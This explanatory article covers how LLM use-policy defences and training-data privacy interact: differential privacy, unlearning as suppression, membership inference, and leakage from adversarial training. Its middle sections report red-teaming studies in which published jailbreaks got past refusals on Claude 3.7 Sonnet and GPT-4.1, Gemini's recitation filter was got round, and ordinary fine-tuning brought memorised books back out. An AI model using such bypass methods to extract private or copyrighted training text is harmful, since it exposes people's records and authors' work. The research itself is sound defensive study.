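# Enforcing a model's use policy and protecting its training data: how each defence exposes the other, and training for both

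## What it means to enforce a use policy and to protect training data

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually want a model to follow a use policy, the provider's rules on what people may use the model for and what it may output. They also want it to reveal nothing about its training data, which can include private messages, licensed text and trade secrets. Suppose a health insurer trains an assistant on past conversations between customers and staff, and its use policy forbids reproducing anyone's private records. A stranger asks for the claims history of Maria Keller, a customer, and the assistant declines, as the policy requires. But Maria's conversations helped set the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a cleverer request might still bring out her words, or someone might work out that she was a customer.

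The rule is realistic. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, some of which test whether a model helps anyone find or disclose other people's private information.

### How providers enforce a use policy

A policy defence is any measure that makes a model keep to its use policy. The common ones are these:

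- Refusal training shows the model examples in which the right answer to a forbidden request is to decline.
- Preference training makes answers that raters preferred more likely than answers they rejected; direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this straight from the pairs, without a separate reward model to score answers.
- A safety classifier is a separate model that flags inputs or outputs that break the policy.
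- Input and output filters block or alter text on its way into or out of the model, for instance by matching it against a list or acting on a classifier's flag.
- Unlearning is further training meant to take chosen data or knowledge, the forget set, out of a model that has already learned it.

Providers use these measures together because none is reliable alone. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan against misuse, which combines safety training with monitoring and restricted access. They would ideally remove dangerous capabilities, but they call this "elusive technically" and warn that it may also damage legitimate uses.

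Safe-completion training, the newer OpenAI method that Yuan and colleagues built into GPT-5, shows what a policy defence measures. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it keeps to the policy and on how helpful it is, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. A very useful answer (0.9) that half breaks the rules (0.5) gets 0.45, while a polite refusal with good alternatives might get 0.6 (0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for policy). Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer, so a model could get full marks while its weights still held every record in the insurer's files.

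Safety-training data are the example prompts, answers, preferences and labels that a developer uses to teach a model or a classifier the use policy. Like any other training data, they may be something an attacker wants.

### What an attacker can learn about training data

A privacy defence is any measure that limits what people can learn about the training data from the model. It has to deal with memorisation, in which a model's weights store specific training examples in a form that someone can recover. The three most important attacks here target different facts.

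Extraction means getting a model to output its training data word for word, or nearly so. For example, an attacker types the opening line of an email from the training set, and the model completes it with the sender's phone number. Researchers test for this with canaries, which are artificial secrets planted in the training data. If a developer plants "the locker code is 4471" and the trained model assigns 4471 a far higher probability than other codes, it has memorised the canary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits this method to the work that first demonstrated extraction from language models in practice.

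In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or a good guess at it, tries to determine whether it was in the training set. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a training set drawn from a study of patients with a rare disease, where learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker checks the model's loss on the record, the measure of error that training reduces, and guesses that the record was in the training set if the loss is unusually low.

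Property inference, also called distribution inference, learns a fact about the training set as a whole. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop whose recommendation model reveals the share of women among its customers, or which products sell best, to a competitor with no interest in individual customers. The paper defines the attack as a game in which a trainer draws a share at random between 0 and 1, collects data with that share, trains a model and gives it to an attacker, who then guesses the share. Without the model, the best guess is one half, which is off by a quarter on average. The attacker's advantage is how much the model lets them reduce that average error.

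### Counting false alarms

Membership inference is the standard measure of privacy, and researchers score it with two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of actual members that an attack correctly calls members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. An attacker can always raise the true-positive rate by answering "member" more often, but this raises the false-positive rate too, so a true-positive rate means little unless the false-positive rate is fixed.

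Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the insurer's training data. One attack detects half the members at a false-positive rate of 10%, so it flags 50 people correctly and 990 wrongly. Another detects only a fifth of the members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it flags 20 people correctly and about 10 wrongly. The first attack has the higher average accuracy across members and non-members (70% against 60%), but anyone who wanted to act on the results would choose the second, because most of the people it flags are members.

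*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) made this argument and changed how the field reports results. Several earlier papers had used false-positive rates equivalent to between 3% and 40%, which are too high to mean much in practice. The paper proposed fixing the rate at a much lower value, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. At 0.1%, the simple loss attack found no members, which is worse than guessing. *LeakBoost* (2026), which introduces a newer attack, still uses the true-positive rate at low false-positive rates as a primary measure.

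### Differential privacy and the bound on membership inference

A defence that stops the attacks known today may still fail against a new one. Differential privacy (DP) gives a guarantee against membership inference by any method, because it limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of training.

Training involves chance (the starting weights, the order of the examples), so a single dataset can lead to many possible models, some more probable than others. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record which the other lacks. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

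Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε, called the privacy budget, limits the factor by which one record can change a probability. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and when ε and δ are both zero, adding or removing the record makes no difference. Developers usually meet the definition by clipping each training update and adding noise to it.

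The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Take any attack on a particular record, and let S be the set of models on which the attack answers "member". If the record was in the training data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If it was not, the probability of landing in S is the false-positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

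With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so an attacker who accepts a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most about 2.7% of members, ignoring δ. Random guessing would identify 1%. The same limit applies whether the attacker has the weights or only a chat window, and however they process the answers, because anything computed from a differentially private model inherits the guarantee.

The protection fades quickly as ε grows. At ε = 3 the ceiling is about 20%, and beyond roughly 4.6 it passes 100% and no longer limits any attack. Large values of ε are still common because adding less noise preserves accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US census, whose release used ε = 19.61. They add that the theory describes the worst case and that leakage in practice is hard to estimate, and they recommend measuring it as well, typically by planting canaries and attacking the model. Such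 an audit can prove that a model leaks, but it cannot prove that a stronger attack would fail.

The guarantee is also limited because it covers a single record, and one person may contribute several. If the insurer's guarantee covers one conversation at ε = 1 and Maria had ten, the factor for all ten is e^10, about 22,000, which is too large to give her useful protection. Differential privacy does little against property inference for the same reason. Moving the share of women in a dataset from 40% to 60% changes a fifth of the records, far more than a one-record guarantee covers. Vassilev and colleagues report that attempts to use differential privacy against property inference have had negative results.

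### Why the goals differ in kind

A use policy requires a finished model to produce only permissible outputs, whatever the input. In principle, a tester could check this without knowing anything about the training data. Privacy depends on how the model compares with the models that would have existed had the data been different. Strictly speaking, differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the model, not of any single model.

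So either goal can be met without the other. Suppose the insurer's assistant refuses every request for a private record, however anyone phrases it, but the interface also reports the probability the model assigns to a given text. An attacker can submit a sentence that Maria might have written and check whether its probability is suspiciously high. If it is, the attacker has learned that she was in the data, even though every output complied with the policy.

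Conversely, suppose a model is trained with differential privacy, at a very small ε, on public web pages, thousands of which explain how to make a dangerous substance. No single page affects the model much, so the privacy guarantee holds, but the model will explain the recipe to anyone who asks. Differential privacy hides information particular to one record, but a use policy mostly concerns information that many records share, which differential privacy leaves in place.

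The goals also differ in how precisely anyone can state them. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, observe that a request to delete certain training examples has a definite target, whereas a request to forget bomb-making requires somebody to decide what the model should withhold. That person can't tell from the data whether to include only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of general chemistry too. Joint training, meaning training designed and tested to meet both the policy goal and the privacy goal, therefore needs two sorts of evidence: attempts to make the finished model misbehave, and a proof or an audit of how much its training data affected it.

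### Suppression and removal

People most often confuse the two goals when discussing unlearning, because "make the model forget this" could mean either. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes suppression, which stops a model from outputting what it still stores, from removal, which takes the stored content out of the weights.

An unlearning method meets the exact standard for removal if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models retrained from scratch on the training data without the forget set, the data to be removed. Since this is rarely attainable for large models, researchers accept approximate versions. A popular one uses the inequality from differential privacy to compare the unlearned model with the retrained one. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that aim to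 match retraining, which would exclude most work on language models. Training a model to answer "I don't know", lowering the probability of certain phrases and filtering the output all change what a user sees, but do not guarantee that the result resembles a model never trained on the data.

Common tests obscure the difference because they count any failure to reproduce the expected answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question therefore gets a perfect score, while a properly retrained model may not. If a developer deletes one atlas from the training data and retrains, the model will still answer that Paris is the capital of France, because many other books mention it.

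There is some direct evidence that current unlearning methods mostly suppress information rather than remove it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 methods on image classifiers by finding internal features tied to the supposedly forgotten class and using them to steer the network. With most of the methods, the class could be recovered at a high rate. The classifiers had a fixed list of classes, so the result is only a warning for language models. The survey *SoK* (2025) treats suppression in language models as a pragmatic choice, because true removal often means changing every parameter, may make the model less useful and is hard to guarantee.

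Suppressing content may be enough to enforce a use policy if the suppression withstands attack, but it does not protect privacy, because the content is still in the model and can be found. Removing the content addresses privacy but may not enforce a use policy. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman, retrain, and still have a model that draws something very like him, since generative models combine what they have learned into outputs that were not in their training data.

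### Three ways the goals collide

Security researchers generally treat enforcing a use policy and protecting training data as separate problems. In its taxonomy, NIST lists privacy compromise and misuse enablement (getting around the restrictions that an owner places on a system) as separate attacker goals, though it notes that the same prompting techniques can serve both. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) put jailbreaks, which are inputs built to bypass a model's safety measures, in one class and extraction and membership inference in another. They criticize most studies for treating such threats in isolation, because one attack can strengthen another. For example, poisoning a model's training data can make membership inference easier.

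The question of how policy defences and training-data attacks affect each other has three possible meanings, and answering it in one sense may not answer it in the others.

Extracting training data can itself breach the use policy. The insurer forbids its assistant to reproduce private records, so an attacker who gets the model to output Maria's claims history violates both the policy and her privacy at once. Protection then depends on whether refusal training and filters can stop the model from outputting text that its weights still contain.

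An attacker may be able to recover the data behind the policy. To teach the assistant what to refuse, the insurer's staff wrote forbidden requests, example refusals and labels, perhaps using real incidents. Someone who extracts these examples, or confirms that a particular one was among them, learns something about what the rules forbid and how the insurer decided on them, and may also expose the people in the incidents. This can happen even if the assistant never breaks a rule when answering ordinary customers.

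Another question is whether the policy defence itself causes a leak. Suppose the insurer builds its output filter from a list of real customers, so that the assistant blocks any answer about Maria Keller but answers freely about an invented person with a similar name. By comparing the two responses, a stranger can infer that Maria is on the list, even if the assistant had learned nothing sensitive about her in training.

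## Why refusal training and filters leave memorised text in the model

Developers mostly rely on refusal training and output filters to stop a chatbot from reproducing private or copyrighted text. Both act on the model's answers, but the text was memorised earlier in training and largely stays in the weights. Someone who undoes the refusal training or gets past the filter can still recover it.

### How post-training hides stored text

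Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text, much of it from websites and books. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into a chatbot. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests, while refusal and preference training teach it which ones to decline.

A model writes one word at a time, and the probability of each possible next word depends on the words so far. For most text, the probability is spread over many candidates. But if a passage occurred often in pretraining, the model may give each correct next word a probability close to 1. At 0.99 per word, the model will reproduce the next 100 words exactly about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 0.5 per word, the chance is about one in 10^30. Long exact matches are so unlikely otherwise that researchers treat them as strong evidence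 of memorisation.

Refusal training can succeed without removing much of what the model has memorised. Suppose it cuts the probability that the model starts a memorised passage from 90% to 0.1%, but leaves the probabilities of the later tokens unchanged. An ordinary user will almost always get a refusal. An attacker who can try 10,000 times should expect the model to start the passage about ten times, and each time it is as likely to produce the rest as it was before the training. The numbers are invented, and real training changes billions of weights at once, but the example illustrates how a policy defence can work as intended without erasing the memorised text.

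Nothing here is particular to pretraining text. A model can memorise its post-training examples too, including those that teach it the policy.

### Extraction from production chatbots

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) developed two attacks that undo a model's alignment, the post-training that makes it follow instructions harmlessly. They used these attacks to recover thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT. Some researchers had hoped that alignment would also protect the training data.

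The group had already extracted text from ChatGPT in 2023. They counted an exact match of about 38 words as a success, and the longest match ran to slightly over 4,000 characters, perhaps two printed pages. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could extract whole books. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025 they tested four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They used eleven books still in copyright in the United States and two in the public domain. Llama 3.1 70B, a model whose weights anyone can download, was already known to have memorised most of these books heavily. In the main tests the researchers supplied no more than the opening sentence or two of a book, so the rest had to come from the model.

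Near-verbatim recall is the share of a book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact passages and in the right order. The calculation starts from the stretches of words that the book and the output have in common. It joins neighbouring stretches separated by at most two words and discards anything under 20 words, then joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything under 100. Recall is the number of matching words that remain, divided by the length of the book. If an 80,000-word novel yields one passage with 2,000 matching words and another with 1,200, the recall is 3,200 / 80,000, or 4%. Passages that the model repeats or puts in the wrong place don't add to the score, so it tends to undercount.

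For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, single runs with the settings that worked best on each model gave these results:

| Model | Did it need a jailbreak? | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of producing the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
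| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first. The researchers got past the refusals with a jailbreak that others had published, which took 258 automated attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with a direct request, although a filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some early Gemini runs until the researchers found a way round it.

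*Harry Potter* was an unusual case, since most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced four books almost whole, two of them in copyright (*Harry Potter* and *1984*). No model got beyond the opening of *The Duchess War*. Ahmed and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because they tuned the procedure separately for each one. As a check, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had been trained, and as expected none of the models could continue it. The study shows that safeguarded chatbots can reproduce entire books, but it doesn't estimate how often they would.

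The percentages are for the four models tested, all of which the companies have since replaced with newer ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface by the end of November 2025. The researchers had reported their results to the companies on 9 September, and when they checked again 90 days later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

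A customer with a legitimate purpose can fine-tune a model and undo the same protection that a jailbreak deliberately attacks. Fine-tuning is further training on a customer's own examples, and OpenAI and Google sell it as a service. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, as a writing assistant for novelists might. Newer models have also superseded these three.

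They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. No model was tested on a book it had been fine-tuned on. For 30 books, the model had been fine-tuned on other works by the same author, and for the other 51, by 32 authors, only on novels by Haruki Murakami. They split each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, gave the model a summary of each excerpt, and collected 100 answers per summary.

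Their measure is a coverage score, the percentage of a book's words that fall inside at least one matching run of five or more words in any of the answers. Words that the model could have copied from the summary don't count. Take a "book" of 200 words:

- One answer matches words 11 to 30 and another matches words 25 to 40. Together they cover words 11 to 40, which is 30 words, because overlapping words count once.
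- A third answer matches words 101 to 112, but the summary already contained words 101 to 106. That leaves six words, still long enough to count.
- A fourth answer matches a run of four words, which is too short.

The coverage is 36 out of 200, or 18%. If the summary had contained words 101 to 108, only four words of the third match would have remained, and the score would have dropped to 15%.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage over the 81 books was 7.36%, and no exact run was longer than 26 words. It followed the summaries and wrote plausible scenes in its own words. Some coverage is unavoidable because all novels share phrases such as "at the end of the day". To measure this baseline, Liu and colleagues compared books with the fine-tuned models' answers about unrelated books, and got an average of 11.10%. The original GPT-4o scored below that, so by this measure it showed no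 sign of memorisation.

After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models rose to 35.24% on books by the author used for fine-tuning and to 48.54% on books by the other 32 authors. The highest scores included GPT-4o's 91.9% on Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 85.9% on *Twilight*, and Gemini's 85.1% on *Sapiens*. The longest passage reproduced word for word in a single answer was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*.

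A coverage of 90% does not mean the model produced a readable copy of nine tenths of a book, because the score pools 100 answers to every summary, and in the tests on unfamiliar authors about three quarters of the covered words lay in runs of five to nine words. Low scores are weak evidence. GPT-4o's 19.6% on Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach*, for instance, is within two standard deviations of the average for unrelated books. Long runs are much stronger evidence, and for some titles they make up most of the coverage. Runs of more than 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline*.

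The models often quoted a different passage from the one summarised in the prompt. Among quoted passages longer than 20 words, 39.9% of GPT-4o's came from another part of the book, as did 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same passage. An input filter that checks requests for protected text would have little to detect, because the answer quotes a scene the request doesn't describe. A customer who fine-tunes a model to imitate an author could publish that author's sentences without knowing it.

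### What the controls show about the cause

The detail in the summaries does not seem to explain why the fine-tuned models reproduced the books. The summaries were about half the length of the excerpts and kept the characters' names and the order of events, but the original GPT-4o received the same summaries and did not reproduce the books. The amount of overlap between a summary and its excerpt also did not predict how much a fine-tuned model recalled. Across 73,170 pairs of excerpt and model, every correlation was close to zero.

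The fine-tuning data can't have supplied the text either, because the test books weren't in it. Learning to imitate the training author would not explain why a model trained on Murakami could reproduce text by Suzanne Collins. Liu and colleagues also repeated the test with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors, and coverage was almost the same as with Murakami (the correlation was 0.98). What a model reproduced therefore depended on the test book and hardly at all on the training author.

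To test whether the fine-tuning task or the training data brings the memorised text out, the researchers fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, and separately on machine-written stories. They tested both versions on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Woolf brought the text out about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on the machine-written stories, with the same task and as many examples as the Murakami training, raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs.

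Their explanation is that fine-tuning on text from pretraining restores the model's access to whatever else it learned then. Woolf's novels are all over the web and were almost certainly in the pretraining data, while the machine-written stories were not. The control fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it covers only one test book and the machine-written stories differ from Woolf's novels in style as well as in being new to the model. Fine-tuning on good novels published after the models' training ended would separate the effect of style from that of novelty.

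The most direct evidence that the text survives post-training comes from Llama-3.1-405B. Meta released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version, so Liu and colleagues could measure the same books in both. The base model's coverage reached 92.0%, with passages of up to 2,680 words. In the instruction-tuned version, coverage was 10.5% to 24.5%, and the lower figure is no more than chance would produce. Fine-tuning that version on Murakami brought coverage back up to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels followed the same pattern, even though all the fine-tuning was in English.

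Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels couldn't have taught Llama the text of other people's books, so the text it recovered must have survived instruction tuning. The rest may be gone from the weights, or fine-tuning may have failed to recover it, so the recovered share is a minimum estimate of how much survived. This is suppression, as the previous section defined it, in a large language model. The evidence from image classifiers was only a reason to suspect it could happen there.

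The commercial models' base versions are not public, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the comparison on them, but their behaviour points to the same conclusion. GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek come from different companies, yet their coverage of individual books was strongly correlated between every pair (0.90 or higher), and they largely recalled the same words. The most likely reason is that they learned from much the same collections. Of the 81 test books, 80 appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books.

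### Whether raising the cost is enough

Imperfect safeguards are still useful if they make extraction cost more than the text is worth, because few people will then attempt it. This argument has some force for novels. Extracting *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about $120, many times the price of a paperback, and Ahmed and colleagues repeat an earlier remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book." Extraction from GPT-4.1 was even harder. It usually took ten to a thousand times as many jailbreak attempts as Claude, and the model refused to continue after the first chapter, when it had produced about 3,200 words.

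That refusal stopped one procedure, but more of the book was still in the weights. The researchers recovered further passages with a more laborious version that supplied more of each book's own text. They also found that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled an identical one, so a developer can't conclude from one refusal that the model will refuse again.

The cost also varied widely. Extracting three quarters of the same novel from Gemini cost $2.44 and required no jailbreak. With fine-tuning, the customer pays for the training once, and the resulting model can then recite many books. Rejecting fine-tuning data that contains copyrighted text would not prevent this, because fine-tuning on Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, had much the same effect.

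The cost of extraction protects private records less than it protects books, because it rises roughly in proportion to length and private records are short. Extracting about 77,000 words of *Harry Potter* from Claude cost about 0.16 cents per word. At that rate, a 200-word note about Maria Keller's treatment would cost about 30 cents, and a former partner or a blackmailer might pay far more than that.

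This sum holds only if the model has memorised the note and the attacker knows how to reach it, and both are less likely than with a bestseller. Liu and colleagues found that books with more ratings on the website Goodreads were much better memorised (a rank correlation of 0.70), presumably because more of their text is online. Maria's note may have appeared only once in the insurer's files. The insurer therefore can't use the experiments on books to estimate what share of its records would leak. But the experiments do suggest that, if the model has memorised a record, refusal training may add very little to the attacker's bill. The mechanism may also extend to personal data. Liu and colleagues cite work by Borkar and colleagues, and by Goel and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on text containing personal information had a similar effect.

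Courts and regulators have begun to consider how well safeguards work. In a 2025 report, the US Copyright Office wrote that effective limits on a model's output make it easier to defend training on copyrighted works as fair use, the American exception that permits some unlicensed copying. Liu and colleagues, one of whom is a copyright scholar, argue that a provider whose safeguards fail this easily may lose some of that defence. A German court went further in a case against OpenAI, holding that text memorised in the weights can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues published. If the ruling stands, making the text harder to extract would not help, because storing it would itself be the infringement.

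### Why exact-match filters miss near copies

An output filter can work even when the model doesn't refuse, so it is a sensible second line of defence. The simplest kind compares each answer with a list of protected texts and blocks any exact run of words above a certain length. But one altered word or comma breaks the run. Suppose the filter blocks runs of 50 words or more, and the model reproduces a 400-word passage with every 40th word wrong. Any reader would call this a copy, but the longest exact run is 39 words, so the filter lets it through.

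Real outputs contain such slips. In one passage from *Frankenstein* produced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ahmed and colleagues counted 141 matching words, initially split into six fragments. Even after they joined fragments no more than two words apart, no piece reached 100 words, so a filter for exact 100-word matches would have missed the passage. The researchers designed their score to tolerate small gaps for this reason.

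Small differences in punctuation and capitalisation can cause an exact text search to miss a match. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest passages recovered from each book and searched for them in two large collections of web text, to find out whether the models could have learned them online. When they required an exact match, an average of 61% of the passages seemed to be missing. When they ignored capital letters and punctuation, the figure fell to 26%. For passages of more than 150 words, it fell from about 90% to 13%. The exact search missed one passage from *The Hunger Games* because of minor differences such as curly quotation marks in place of straight ones. The study did not test a filter, but a filter that compares exact strings would miss passages for the same reason.

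A developer can fix the punctuation problem by making the filter ignore punctuation. Choosing the run length is harder, because a filter that looks for shorter runs catches more altered copies but also blocks text that wasn't copied. In the comparison with unrelated books, matching runs of five or more words covered 11% of one novel, so a filter set at five words would keep blocking ordinary sentences.

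When Google's filter for Gemini 2.5 Pro detects recitation, it returns an empty answer with a notice that gives the book's title and the position of the matching text. This happened often enough to lower some of Gemini's scores in the fine-tuning study. *Twilight* and *Sapiens* both triggered the filter. Gemini's coverage of *Twilight* was 57.3%, against GPT-4o's 85.9%, but its coverage of *Sapiens* still reached 85.1%, the highest of the three models. Liu and colleagues infer that Google must keep copies of these books to recognise them. A list of protected texts can itself become a source of leaks.

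Even a perfect filter for near copies would not fully protect personal data. It checks wording, which is copyright's main concern, but Maria's privacy depends on the facts. If the assistant tells a stranger that Maria Keller claimed for a knee operation in March, it violates her privacy whether or not the sentence matches her file. The models in these studies could pass on content without the wording. GPT-4.1, for example, had zero near-verbatim recall of *A Game of Thrones* but wrote scenes with the novel's characters and events. To catch a paraphrased disclosure about Maria, a filter would have to recognise the claim in any phrasing, and the insurer would have to specify which claims to look for.

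## How robust training and safety classifiers expose their own training examples

A developer can train a model on jailbreaks to help it resist them, and can supplement a filter that only matches wording with a safety classifier that responds to meaning. Both defences learn from examples, and the most realistic examples come from real users, so Maria Keller's messages may enter the insurer's system a second time, as training data for the defence. Experiments on image classifiers showed that hardening a model can make its training examples easier to identify. More recently, researchers identified some of the conversations used to train safety classifiers.

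### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training was first developed for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat with faint changes to its pixels that a classifier labels "truck". The defence is to train on such altered inputs, which amounts to solving

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max_{x′ within r of xᵢ} ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ).

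θ stands for the model's weights, xᵢ is the i-th of n training examples, yᵢ is its label, ℓ is the loss, and r is the largest change allowed to an example. The inner maximum finds the altered version of each example on which the model does worst. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those versions. For images, r = 8/255 means that no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps of brightness. Some methods also add the ordinary loss on the unaltered examples, multiplied by a factor that the developer chooses.

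The developer wants the model to be stable around every input, but training can only make it stable around the training examples. A robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, correctly labelled 96% of its training images after an attack altered them, but only 47% of altered images it had not trained on.

An attacker can exploit that gap by altering a picture and guessing "member" if the classifier still labels it correctly and "non-member" if it doesn't. The guess is right for 96% of members and 53% of non-members, or about 75% of the time with equal numbers of each. The same test is no better than chance against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which mislabelled all the altered images.

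### What the image experiments found

The CIFAR-10 figures come from *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019), which tested six defences. Three of them train on altered images that an attack generates. The other three are verifiable defences, which calculate an upper limit on the loss within distance r and train the model to lower that limit.

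The researchers scored attacks by membership advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50% on equal numbers of members and non-members. An accuracy of 75.67%, for example, gives an advantage of 51.34%. The best attacks on each dataset achieved the following:

| Dataset | Advantage, ordinary model | Highest advantage, robust model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (faces of 38 people) | 11.70% | 52.10% | 4.5 |
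| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 14.24% | 28.98% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 14.86% | 51.34% | 3.5 |

The ratios are for the most exposed robust model on each dataset. The other two defences tested on the full CIFAR-10 set raised the advantage to about 34%, a little over twice the ordinary model's.

Further experiments support the explanation that fitting a neighbourhood around each example causes the extra leakage. When the researchers widened the neighbourhood on CIFAR-10, the attack's accuracy rose from 57.4% for the ordinary model to 66.5% at r = 2/255, 72.4% at 4/255 and 75.7% at 8/255. It also rose with the share of training images that they altered, reaching 67.2% when they altered half. Larger models leaked more too. Song and colleagues compare robust training to adding many "virtual" training points around each real one, and a model needs more capacity to fit them.

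They also measured the influence of individual images directly by removing ten images from the training set, retraining the model and recording how much its confidence on those images changed. They repeated this until they had results for 60 images. The robust model's confidence changed more than the ordinary model's. Robust training had therefore increased the influence of single records, which is what differential privacy limits.

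The verifiable defences did not increase leakage on Fashion-MNIST, where attacks on the defended models were right 50.4% to 52.7% of the time, against 57.1% for the ordinary model. But the defended models fitted their training data poorly, labelling only 75% to 90% of it correctly. When the researchers trained a model with one of these defences on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which was small enough for the model to fit, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%. A robust model seems to leak more when its defence works on the training examples but not on new ones.

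These experiments predate the field's move to evaluating attacks at low false-positive rates, and the simple test described above wrongly flags 47% of non-members. The advantage shows that robust training made the model respond more differently to members and non-members, but not how many people an attacker could confidently identify.

### When robust training leaks less

Robust training does not always increase leakage. In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) worked out when it does for a simple classifier that separates two groups. Each coordinate of an example is drawn at random, with an average of μ in the first group and −μ in the second, and the same spread σ in both. Hayes measured leakage by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples.

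If r is smaller than μ, robust training produces the larger gap whenever the number of training examples n satisfies

n > (σ² / 2μr) × ln((μ + r) / (μ − r)).

With μ = σ = 1 and r = 0.5, the right-hand side is ln 3, or about 1.1, so two examples are enough for robust training to leak more. If r = 2μ, robust training always produces the smaller gap. But 2μ is the distance between the two group averages, so a change that large can turn a typical member of one group into a typical member of the other. Hayes concedes that the altered example should then arguably have the other label.

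The reversal also appeared on CIFAR-10 at an ordinary setting, r = 8/255, but only with very little data. Robust models trained on 200 to 500 images resisted membership inference better than standard ones. As the training set grew, leakage fell for both kinds of model, but faster for the standard ones, so with the full training set the robust models were more exposed. A developer can't assume the effect will have the same direction or size on a new task, and language is a very different task from labelling small photographs.

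### Membership inference on pretrained language models

How much a language model reveals about which texts it was trained on depends heavily on the stage of training that used them. Pretraining typically uses an enormous number of texts once each, so most leave little trace.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) measured that trace in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using the likelihood-ratio attack introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of reference models, some trained with the text and some without, because a low loss alone may only mean that the text is easy for any model to predict. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, and used 128 reference models in most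 of the attacks.

The main measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that an attack gives a random member of the training set a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. When each model was trained for one pass over a training set of the size recommended for it, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model scored 0.553. So even an attacker who trained 128 copies of a model would learn fairly little about most pretraining texts, at least at these sizes. Today's leading models are far larger, and training that many reference copies of one would be prohibitively expensive.

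The attack worked better when a model was trained on the same texts more than once. When the researchers halved one model's dataset and trained on it twice, keeping the total amount of training the same, the attack's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For another model, it rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. At very low false-positive rates, however, the true-positive rate was sometimes lower after later passes than after earlier ones. Texts used late in training also tended to be easier to identify.

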